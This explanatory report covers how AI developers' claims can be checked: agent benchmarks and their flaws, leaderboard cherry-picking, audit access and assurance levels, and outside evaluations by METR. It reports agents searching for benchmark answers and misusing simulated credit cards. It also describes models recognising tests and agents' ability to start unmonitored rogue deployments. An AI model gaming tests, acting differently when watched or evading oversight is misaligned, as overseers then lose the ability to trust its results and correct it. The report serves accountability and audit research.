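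Cognition's benchmark score of 13.86% lies well inside the range from 5% to 36%, so on this evidence it could have been a fair guide to how often Devin would succeed at Answer.AI, although news reports treated the trial as a refutation of Cognition. The trial does conflict with the impression left by the video and by the phrase "software engineer". It also revealed wasted time and unreadable code, which a pass rate does not measure.

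### Devin since then

Nearly all the later figures come from Cognition or its business partners. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) states that customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier.

That is a better measure than a benchmark in one way, because a customer decided that each change was worth having. It is still hard to compare with Answer.AI's 15%, because customers choose what to give Devin and learn over a year what suits it. Cognition recommends giving it tasks with clear requirements that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. The company does not say how many changes people corrected before merging them. It concedes that Devin cannot handle an ambiguous project alone and usually does worse when the user adds instructions partway through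 a task.

Cognition has also become more open about its suppliers. In 2025 it announced that it had rebuilt Devin for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, making it twice as fast and 12% better on the company's own tests. Anthropic's *Building an autonomous AI engineer* credits an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, with a 3.5-fold rise in the pull requests merged each week. Both companies benefit from this claim, and the weekly total would also rise if customers simply used Devin more. But if the claim is even roughly right, much of the improvement came from a model that Cognition's competitors could also pay to use.

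By May 2026, Cognition had a valuation of $26 billion and revenue at an annual rate of $492 million, according to its *More Devins in More Places* (2026). The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* puts the rate a year earlier at $37 million. Part of the growth came from buying Windsurf, another maker of programming tools, in July 2025. Even so, large banks do not usually keep paying for software that fails six times out of seven, so the 2026 product is probably useful to many of them, but that does not make the claims of March 2024 accurate.

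### Passing the tests and being usable

A correct score can still mislead buyers. In August 2025 METR published a small study of how far automatic tests overstate an agent's usefulness. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken people between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent could not see the tests used to grade it.

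The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and asked whether the project could merge them without substantial extra work. None qualified, including the four that had passed. This is what they found wrong with those four:

| Problem | Submissions, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| The agent had not written adequate tests of its own | 4 |
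| Documentation was missing or below the project's standard | 3 |
| Formatting or similar errors | 3 |
| Code was hard to read or maintain, or had other faults | 2 |
| The main function did not work properly | 1 |

Despite the figure of "none", the agent had done useful work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the whole task. An employer would, however, be badly wrong to read "38%" as the share of tasks it could hand over entirely.

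The finding that none were fit to merge is uncertain because it rests on only four submissions that passed the tests. Even if half of all such submissions were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. METR's agent also used a basic scaffold, and both projects have stricter standards than most software projects. In a larger study in March 2026, METR asked people who maintain such projects to judge agents' solutions to SWE-bench problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also reject some code written by people.

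The same gap exists for an agent that books travel. An automatic test can confirm that a ticket to Lisbon exists, but usually will not detect a six-hour layover or a fare the user's employer refuses to reimburse.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Developers can also mislead by choosing which true scores to publish. The best-documented case concerns chat models, not agents. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Developers advertise their place in the resulting ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

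Choosing the highest of many scores overstates performance even if nobody cheats. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true level. A rival that tests only one version will on average score at its true level.

Meta then advertised second place in the ranking, which it had earned with a version adjusted for conversation, not the model people could download. The downloadable model came 32nd when the site tested it. The site's operators said Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected of developers, and they changed the policy. They disputed other parts of the study and argued that it is not unfair for one company to submit more versions than another. Some of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the study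 criticised, but Meta itself had disclosed, in small print in its announcement, that it used an experimental version.

### Benchmarks that reward the wrong thing

An honest developer can unknowingly publish a misleading score if the benchmark is flawed. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks and drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They estimated that benchmark flaws can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms, than it is.

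One of the benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline. Some of its customers ask for things the rules forbid, and the correct outcome is then an unchanged booking. The grading program mainly checks the final state of the bookings, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. An agent that passed all the tasks requiring no action could score 60% overall while succeeding at only about 35% of the others.

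In another benchmark, WebArena, an agent had to work out how long a journey would take. It answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grading program marked this correct although the right answer was 63 minutes.

Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. In 2024, Cognition found a SWE-bench problem that could be solved only by producing an error message whose exact wording the problem description never gave. In February 2026, OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that people had already checked for fairness. It audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had defects, such as tests that rejected working solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory, which inflates scores. Companies had been advertising their scores on the benchmark for about a year and a half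 when OpenAI stopped reporting its own and advised other developers to do the same.

Reading the records of what an agent did can uncover faults that don't show up in its score. A team led from Princeton University did this on a large scale for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 attempts in all, for about $40,000. Some agents had searched the internet for the benchmark's answers instead of doing the task. Others had misused credit cards in simulated flight bookings. The team used a language model to search the records because people would have taken far too long to read them, and it published the records so that others could check its work for mistakes.

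Each attempt cost less than $2, which is cheap by the standards of the companies being tested. But the team could only study agents it could run itself, on tasks whose answers it knew.

### People doing work sold as automated

Testing how well an agent works cannot reveal whether its developer hired people to do the work, because those people may do it well. US prosecutors accuse the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of hiding that it relied on people in this way. Nate told users that its software could complete a purchase at almost any online shop with one tap, filling in the size, delivery address and payment details.

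In April 2025 the US Attorney in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's artificial intelligence completed purchases, when the rate of automation was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, filed a civil case on similar grounds. The claims in the indictment are allegations rather than court findings.

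If the allegations are true, a customer who ordered shoes would have received the right pair, but would have been wrong to assume that the company was honest and that no stranger would read the address and card details. The charges concern investors because securities law protects them. Users could have suspected something only from indirect signs, such as purchases that took longer than software should need.

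The facts about Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps, are less clear than many people believe. In 2019, when it was called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers did most of the work the company attributed to AI. A former executive made similar accusations in a lawsuit. The company entered insolvency in May 2025 amid accusations that it had misreported its finances, and a story spread worldwide that its AI had been 700 engineers in India.

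Orosz repeated the story at first, but withdrew it after interviewing former employees. They said that Builder.ai had openly employed outside programmers to write its customers' apps, and that a separate team had built real AI tools. The company's insolvency is documented. Some reporting supports the allegation that it exaggerated its automation, but the claim that 700 people pretended to be a chatbot appears to be false.

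### Another company's model under a new name

A developer can also conceal whose model its product is built on. On 19 March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, launched its Composer 2 model. The announcement described the training but did not mention that Cursor had started from another company's model. Soon afterwards a user found an identifier in the software's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

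Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Kimi. Lee Robinson, an employee, said that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Outsiders cannot check that figure. Aman Sanger, one of the founders, called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi at the start.

Some people also accused Cursor of breaking Kimi's licence, which requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Moonshot then said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partner, and congratulated Cursor on the launch. The alleged breach has not been established, although the omission has.

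Cursor's extra training may well have made Composer 2 better at programming than Kimi, and a customer who cared only about the code could test that. Other decisions depend on which base model Cursor used. A bank might have a rule against Chinese models, and a security team would want to know whether anyone had found a backdoor or other weakness in the original, since further training does not always remove it. Tests of Kimi alone would not have been enough for either of them, because Cursor's training had changed the model.

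Cognition did something similar in October 2025, when it said that its programming model SWE-1.5 used "a leading open-source base model" without naming it. Customers at least knew that the name was missing and could ask for it. Composer 2's customers learned of the omission only because Cursor had left a recognisable name in its network traffic, a name it could have changed before the launch.

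## What would independent verification require?

Cursor's customers found out whose model they were using because one of them happened to look at the network traffic. Independent verification means that someone the developer does not control deliberately checks the developer's claim, using evidence the developer did not select. What the checker needs depends on the claim.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

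| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Access needed | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent completes 90% of a certain kind of task | Results on new tasks the developer has not seen, graded by people who know the work | The version customers use, with enough attempts | Rare but costly failures; special treatment of the tester's account |
| The developer does not train on customer data | The training data and records of its origin; the software that moves data out of customer accounts; interviews with engineers | Data stores, code, logs and staff | A copy that appears in no record; training by a supplier |
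| The safeguards are active | Attacks on the live product; its current settings and a record of every change to them | The live product, its settings and logs, and ideally a version without safeguards for comparison | Exemptions for some customers or for the developer's own staff |
| Training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations | A record of every chip the company owns or rents and what it ran, compared with suppliers' bills | Data centre records, contracts and invoices | Chips rented through another company; computing that the definition leaves out |
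| The company follows its own safety policy | Minutes, test results and messages from before each release, compared with the policy | Internal documents, and staff in several departments | Decisions made in conversation; staff too worried about their jobs to speak |

Outsiders can sometimes disprove a developer's claim that it does not train on customer emails, even though they could never confirm it. For example, a customer could invent a hotel, mention it in a few emails, and ask the developer's next model about it. If the model repeats details from the emails, the developer probably trained on them. If it doesn't, the customer has learned little, because models do not retain most of what appears only once or twice in their training data.

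A claim that a developer never does something is especially hard to confirm, because the auditor needs to see everything. Suppose an auditor opens 300 files chosen at random from a list of 10,000 training files. If 100 of the 10,000 contain customer emails, the auditor has about a 95% chance of opening at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 3%. If the developer left that file off the list, the chance is zero. An auditor therefore also has to check that the list is complete, for instance by comparing the total size of the listed files with the amount of storage the developer pays for.

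The claim must also be specific enough that a check could show it to be false. A company that promises to "consider" safety tests before a release can keep that promise and release the agent whatever the results.

### What each kind of access allows

Black-box access shows an auditor only how a system responds to inputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than this. At the time, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied almost entirely on black-box access.

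Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If an agent refuses to email a password to a stranger, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the message. The difference will matter if the developer ever removes the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the agent's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

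White-box access, which includes the model's weights, lets an auditor calculate how a small change to any part of an input would affect the output, and repeatedly make the changes that bring the model closer to failing. Without the weights, the auditor has to work by trial and error, which takes far longer. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones.

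An auditor who can train the model a little further can also look for abilities that the developer tried to remove. In some experiments, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor with black-box access can only search for examples of a model pandering to users' political views, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity represents those views at all. If it doesn't, the model can't be tailoring its answers to them. However, the tools for reading this activity are still unreliable, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some simple models can contain backdoors that an auditor could not detect even with access to the weights.

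Most of the evidence in the table above lies outside the model's answers and weights. The weights do not record who approved a release, for example. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to code, training data, documents and internal test results. This information also helps auditors choose better tests. If the developer's staff have already found that an agent obeys instructions hidden in PDF files, the auditor can start by testing for that.

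*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. This access produces evidence about the particular system under audit, and auditors can repeat the tests cheaply, with less risk of a leak than under fuller access. An auditor who had only documents could describe how a company meant its agent to behave, but would not know whether it behaved that way.

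In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can make up for a lack of access with more queries or more computing power. For each audit task, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the target model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor itself was.

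| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detect whether a developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers |
| Detect lies | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to a single internal layer; further layers added little |

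A developer that refuses to show its model's internals might reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. Extra queries would be a poor substitute if an auditor suspected the developer of doctoring the evidence. The researchers tested small classifiers that they had built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs probably do not apply to a commercial agent.

### Four levels of assurance

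In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but aims to make auditing possible rather than become the main auditor.

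AVERI's proposal, published the same month, is for audits of whole companies. An auditor who examined only one model could reach a correct conclusion about it and still mislead readers about the company. Staff might be using another version with fewer safeguards. The company might have changed the system prompt since the audit, or connected a model that is safe in conversation to tools that make it dangerous. It might also protect its product well but keep the weights on a server that thieves can reach.

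The proposal grades audits by how much a sceptical reader can rely on them, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. The grade applies to the audit, not the company, so a company could get a highly critical report at AAL-3 or a favourable one at AAL-1. AVERI calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor assumes | What the audit could miss |
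|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Mainly one system, through black-box access to several versions, with some safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents and key staff | The company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems, with some access to their internals; logs, safety arguments and past incidents; staff in several departments; a sample of the company's own tests, run again | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Undisclosed training runs; skilful or long-running fraud |
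| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Anything the auditor chooses, including all weights, training data and computing records, with constant monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus signed hardware records, surprise inspections and tests that take chips apart, by several separate teams | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | Ways of cheating that no expert has thought of |

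If a developer claimed that it deletes screenshots of customers' browsing after 30 days, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and accept a signed statement that staff follow it. An AAL-2 auditor would interview the engineers and look for old screenshots in a sample of the storage. An AAL-3 auditor could search any of the company's machines and would monitor them for years. An AAL-4 auditor would consider that the company might be hiding a copy and would look for machines missing from its records. The proposal takes this last level from arms control and suggests it for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

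AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice when the proposal came out. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. The few who could test a model before release rarely had more than a few weeks, and they almost never saw its training data or internals. AVERI counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for every company whose models are within a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

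AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 impossible with existing methods, partly because nobody knows how to establish that a company has left nothing out. An employee can switch off a safety feature in seconds or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Either could matter more than anything in the documents, so auditors would also have to detect such events as they happened. The information auditors need most is often what the company most wants to protect. Cryptographers have methods for proving a fact without revealing the data behind it, but they had tried these only on small models or found them too slow for large ones. AVERI guessed that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began at once.

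The proposal leaves out companies that only build on other developers' models, such as HubSpot with Breeze. AVERI reasons that auditing a model developer improves every product built on its model, and that an audit of the product would not be fully credible unless the model developer were audited too. That is true, but an audit of the model developer, like a model's system card, does not cover the finished agent. Someone buying an agent built on another company's model would need a separate audit of the agent.

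### Who pays the auditor and who reads the report

AVERI's proposal would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company it audits or selling it consulting. Staff who moved between auditors and developers would usually have to wait before working on an audit of their former employer. An auditor's pay could not depend on its findings, and the auditor should avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other industries often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist firm that audited five AI developers for equal fees would get 20% from each, so AVERI concedes that the limit might have to be higher for AI auditors.

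Even an auditor with a fixed fee may want the client to hire it again. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. AVERI wants something similar for AI, perhaps with insurers or an industry levy paying the auditors, and at AAL-3 it rules out payment by the audited company. However, repeating a judgement about whether a company followed its safety policy would be much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again.

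Independent verification depends as much on where the evidence comes from as on who pays for the audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, scores each audit on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor runs on the same kind of model as the system it is checking, and how well the evidence is protected against tampering. The audit's grade is the lowest of the three scores. A government inspector's audit would therefore get a low grade if it relied on logs that the developer could have edited, as would an AI auditor's check of invoices drafted by a model from its own family. Under the protocol, AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person must issue the audit opinion.

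Governments and non-profits are not automatically independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's centre for testing AI, officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, had received requests to report informally to a White House office. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reported that critics have attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that existing standards call for independent review but give little guidance on how to achieve it.

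AVERI would send the full report to the company's board and relevant executives, and sometimes to a regulator. The public would get a summary with the scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. The company could correct errors in the draft and have its objections recorded, but an arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. If the company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion about what it withheld.

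### The industry's narrower account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives outside assessors a smaller role. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions. For confirmation, an assessor checks the developer's own work, for instance by repeating a test or examining whether a quiz about germs measures the ability to build a biological weapon. For robustness, the assessor tests the same safety claim with methods it chooses, including attempts to break the safeguards. For supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

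The Frontier Model Forum excludes broader auditing and checks of legal compliance from its account. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and assessors receive only the minimum information they need. Its members' reasons have some merit. A company's own staff know its systems best, and qualified assessors are scarce, so it makes sense to use them where the danger is greatest.

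Assessments of this kind could help a lot in checking the claims in the first table about task success and safeguards, but much less in checking the claims about customer data, compute or the company's conduct. A developer that chooses the time and depth of each assessment also decides which of its claims go untested. Supplementation is useful but is not verification, because the outside expert is helping the developer do its own testing.

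### Why findings expire

If a developer updated its model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o in its first year, the findings of a three-month audit would usually describe a version that customers no longer had. Changes to the scaffold can also make findings out of date. For example, a finding that an agent never pays without asking no longer applies once the developer raises the amount it may spend without approval.

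AVERI proposes attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the product. If one of these changes, the certificate lapses or drops to a lower level until an auditor has checked again. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, and would review new models and serious incidents as they arose. Software would monitor the product's behaviour continuously.

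Nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. Auditors would never finish if they had to review every prompt edit, but reviewing only new models would have missed the bug that made Claude Code forgetful in 2026, because the model hadn't changed.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during the tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of designing AI safety tests that a company cannot cheat in this way.

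With AI, the model itself may recognise the test even if its developer is honest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in such a test. That does not show that the model behaved better as a result. But suppose an agent suspected a test in 96% of tests and never in ordinary use, and always behaved well when it was suspicious. If it mishandled one in 100 real payments, testers would record one in 2,500, a twenty-fifth of the real failure rate.

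Running more tests would not fix this problem, and would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* supports black-box audits partly because their results are sure to match how a system behaves in practice, and the problem weakens that argument too. Auditors can make their tests more like real work, examine the model's internals, or study records of what the agent did for actual customers. Those records are the most direct evidence, but they contain many private emails and payments, so the auditor would need customers' permission or a way to analyse the records without reading them.

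### Objections to auditing

Developers worry most about leaks. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run white-box tests on the developer's own computers, so that the weights never leave. The auditors could write their tests on a mock model first, or work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work inside nuclear plants. Contracts and professional penalties would discourage auditors from revealing what they learn. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them. That is fair, but auditors would add to the risk from employees, and an auditor who visits several rivals has more secrets to leak. Casper and colleagues also admit that some test results could allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights, and that nobody has yet designed a system that is both flexible enough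 for auditors and secure enough for developers.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. At $600,000, an AAL-1 audit would cost Anthropic about 0.006% of what it spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. For a start-up the size of Cognition when it announced Devin, the same audit could cost as much as employing several engineers. AVERI would reserve the more expensive levels for companies whose mistakes could do the most harm, and hopes that automation will bring prices down. Its estimates leave open how much staff time an audit would take from the company being audited, and how long it might delay a release.

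Critics also fear that audits will turn into box-ticking. With no agreed standard, a company can look for the auditor with the easiest checklist. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI systems made up of several parts, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and over half the documents did not specify the auditor's role. American aviation rules, by contrast, require outside auditors to complete a set course of training.

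AVERI proposes fixing the goals of an audit, letting the methods change as AI does, and creating a public body to inspect the auditors and ban bad ones. Its model is the board that the United States set up to supervise financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a different kind of body, an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who compared it to the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could build up expertise quickly, but if the developers paid for it and wrote its rules, someone else would still have to check its work.

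There are also too few auditors. AVERI estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. Demand will grow, because Illinois has become the first US state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). AVERI suggests training academics, pairing large accounting firms with small specialist groups, and protecting honest auditors from lawsuits that could cost them far more than they earn. Strict independence rules would exclude some of the experts the profession needs, because many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies have worked for one and own shares in it. AVERI would partly resolve this conflict by letting them work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no such ties.

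The record of financial auditing is the hardest objection to answer. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be false. AVERI admits that financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, and that the public expects more of them than auditors promise. It proposes separating auditing from consulting, changing who pays for audits, and printing the assurance level on every report so that readers know what the auditor took for granted. Yet AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels it considered achievable soon, both assume that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor.

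The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents and screenshots supplied by Wirecard and a trustee, without checking with the Singapore bank that supposedly held up to €1 billion of the money. An auditor would make the same mistake if it accepted an AI developer's own record of its training runs without checking with the cloud company that rented the developer its chips.

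## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see and publish?

METR worked under confidentiality agreements when it first examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and it did not consider itself an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes those exercises as informal pilots that provided no meaningful oversight. By 2026 several companies were showing METR far more, and the hardest arguments were about what it could tell the public.

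### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concluded that the agents plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

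Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's full written reasoning, which customers often see only in summary. Each also supplied private information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR chose its own tests of the models but relied largely on the companies' accounts of their monitoring and rate of progress. This evidence is close to what an auditor would have at AAL-1, the lowest of AVERI's four grades.

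METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but no company had the right to approve the report. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some of its reports for approval.

METR said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved its information for release. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims because it could not solidly defend them and they had little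 to do with the main question. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Silent withdrawal is the most serious of these limits, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave. If six companies join and two withdraw after the evaluator finds serious problems at them, the public reads a reassuring report about the other four. The pilot's report names four companies, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth joined and withdrew.

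Participation was voluntary, so METR had little power to insist on stricter terms. It acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the option to leave and how hard it resisted redactions. A reader commenting on METR's summary put it more bluntly, writing, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

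The lack of comparisons hurts customers most. A business choosing between agents from Google and OpenAI would want to know which company monitors its own agents more closely, and METR was in a position to judge.

### Two reviews of one risk report

METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model.

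METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, because the survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse. METR also criticised how the survey framed them, and its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it.

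The small sample matters more than the miscounted answer. Even if all 20 employees had answered "no", up to about one in seven of their colleagues could have answered "yes", by the same calculation that applies to 20 correct flight bookings. This estimate assumes that Anthropic chose the 20 at random and that the employees judged the model accurately.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the model's release, METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

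METR published two versions of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The original covers the risk report as METR received it, and the updated one accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make before publishing the report. In the updated version, METR still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion, even with those changes. METR recommends reading the original, and each version has an appendix explaining how the two differ. If an evaluator publishes only its review of a corrected report, readers may not learn what it found wrong with the earlier one.

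### Promises and conditions in September

Companies usually gave outside testers much less than this before a release. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, but the summary does not show which sentences Anthropic changed.

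Later that month, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said they would welcome embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access close to an employee's.

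On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied with a letter. Dozens of people signed it, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported, they set these conditions:

- Evaluators get the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
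- They can speak directly to the board and the company's other governing bodies.
- They are free to publish their results, and the company may not retaliate.
- Each company takes in several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

The ban on retaliation addresses a weakness that METR admitted in its pilot. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to let a doubtful redaction pass. A company can still punish an evaluator by declining to renew the arrangement without giving a reason. The last condition helps with that, because a company would find it harder to explain dropping one critical evaluator while keeping several others.

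Members of the coalition would gain influence if companies accepted the letter's conditions, because some members would do the evaluating. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and people with no obvious stake also signed the letter. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said his company supported the idea of embedded evaluators.

### An evaluator that is also a customer

On the same day, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff would attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic would fund the work directly.

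Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would be trained on Claude. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code.

Accenture's conflict of interest in auditing Anthropic comes from the rest of their partnership, in which Accenture earns money by helping its clients adopt Claude. It would find that harder after publishing a report that Claude was unsafe. AVERI's ban on consulting would not quite cover this, because Accenture sells advice about Claude to other companies and not to Anthropic, but the temptation to go easy is similar. Accenture would not depend on Anthropic's fees, since even $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its 2025 revenue of almost $70 billion, far below the usual limits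 on what an auditor may earn from one client.

The choice has some advantages. Qualified assessors are scarce, and Accenture can recruit and train on a scale that a small non-profit cannot. It also knows how Claude behaves in ordinary offices, where most specialist evaluators have less experience. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its announcement, saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources and that it was paying because neither existed yet.

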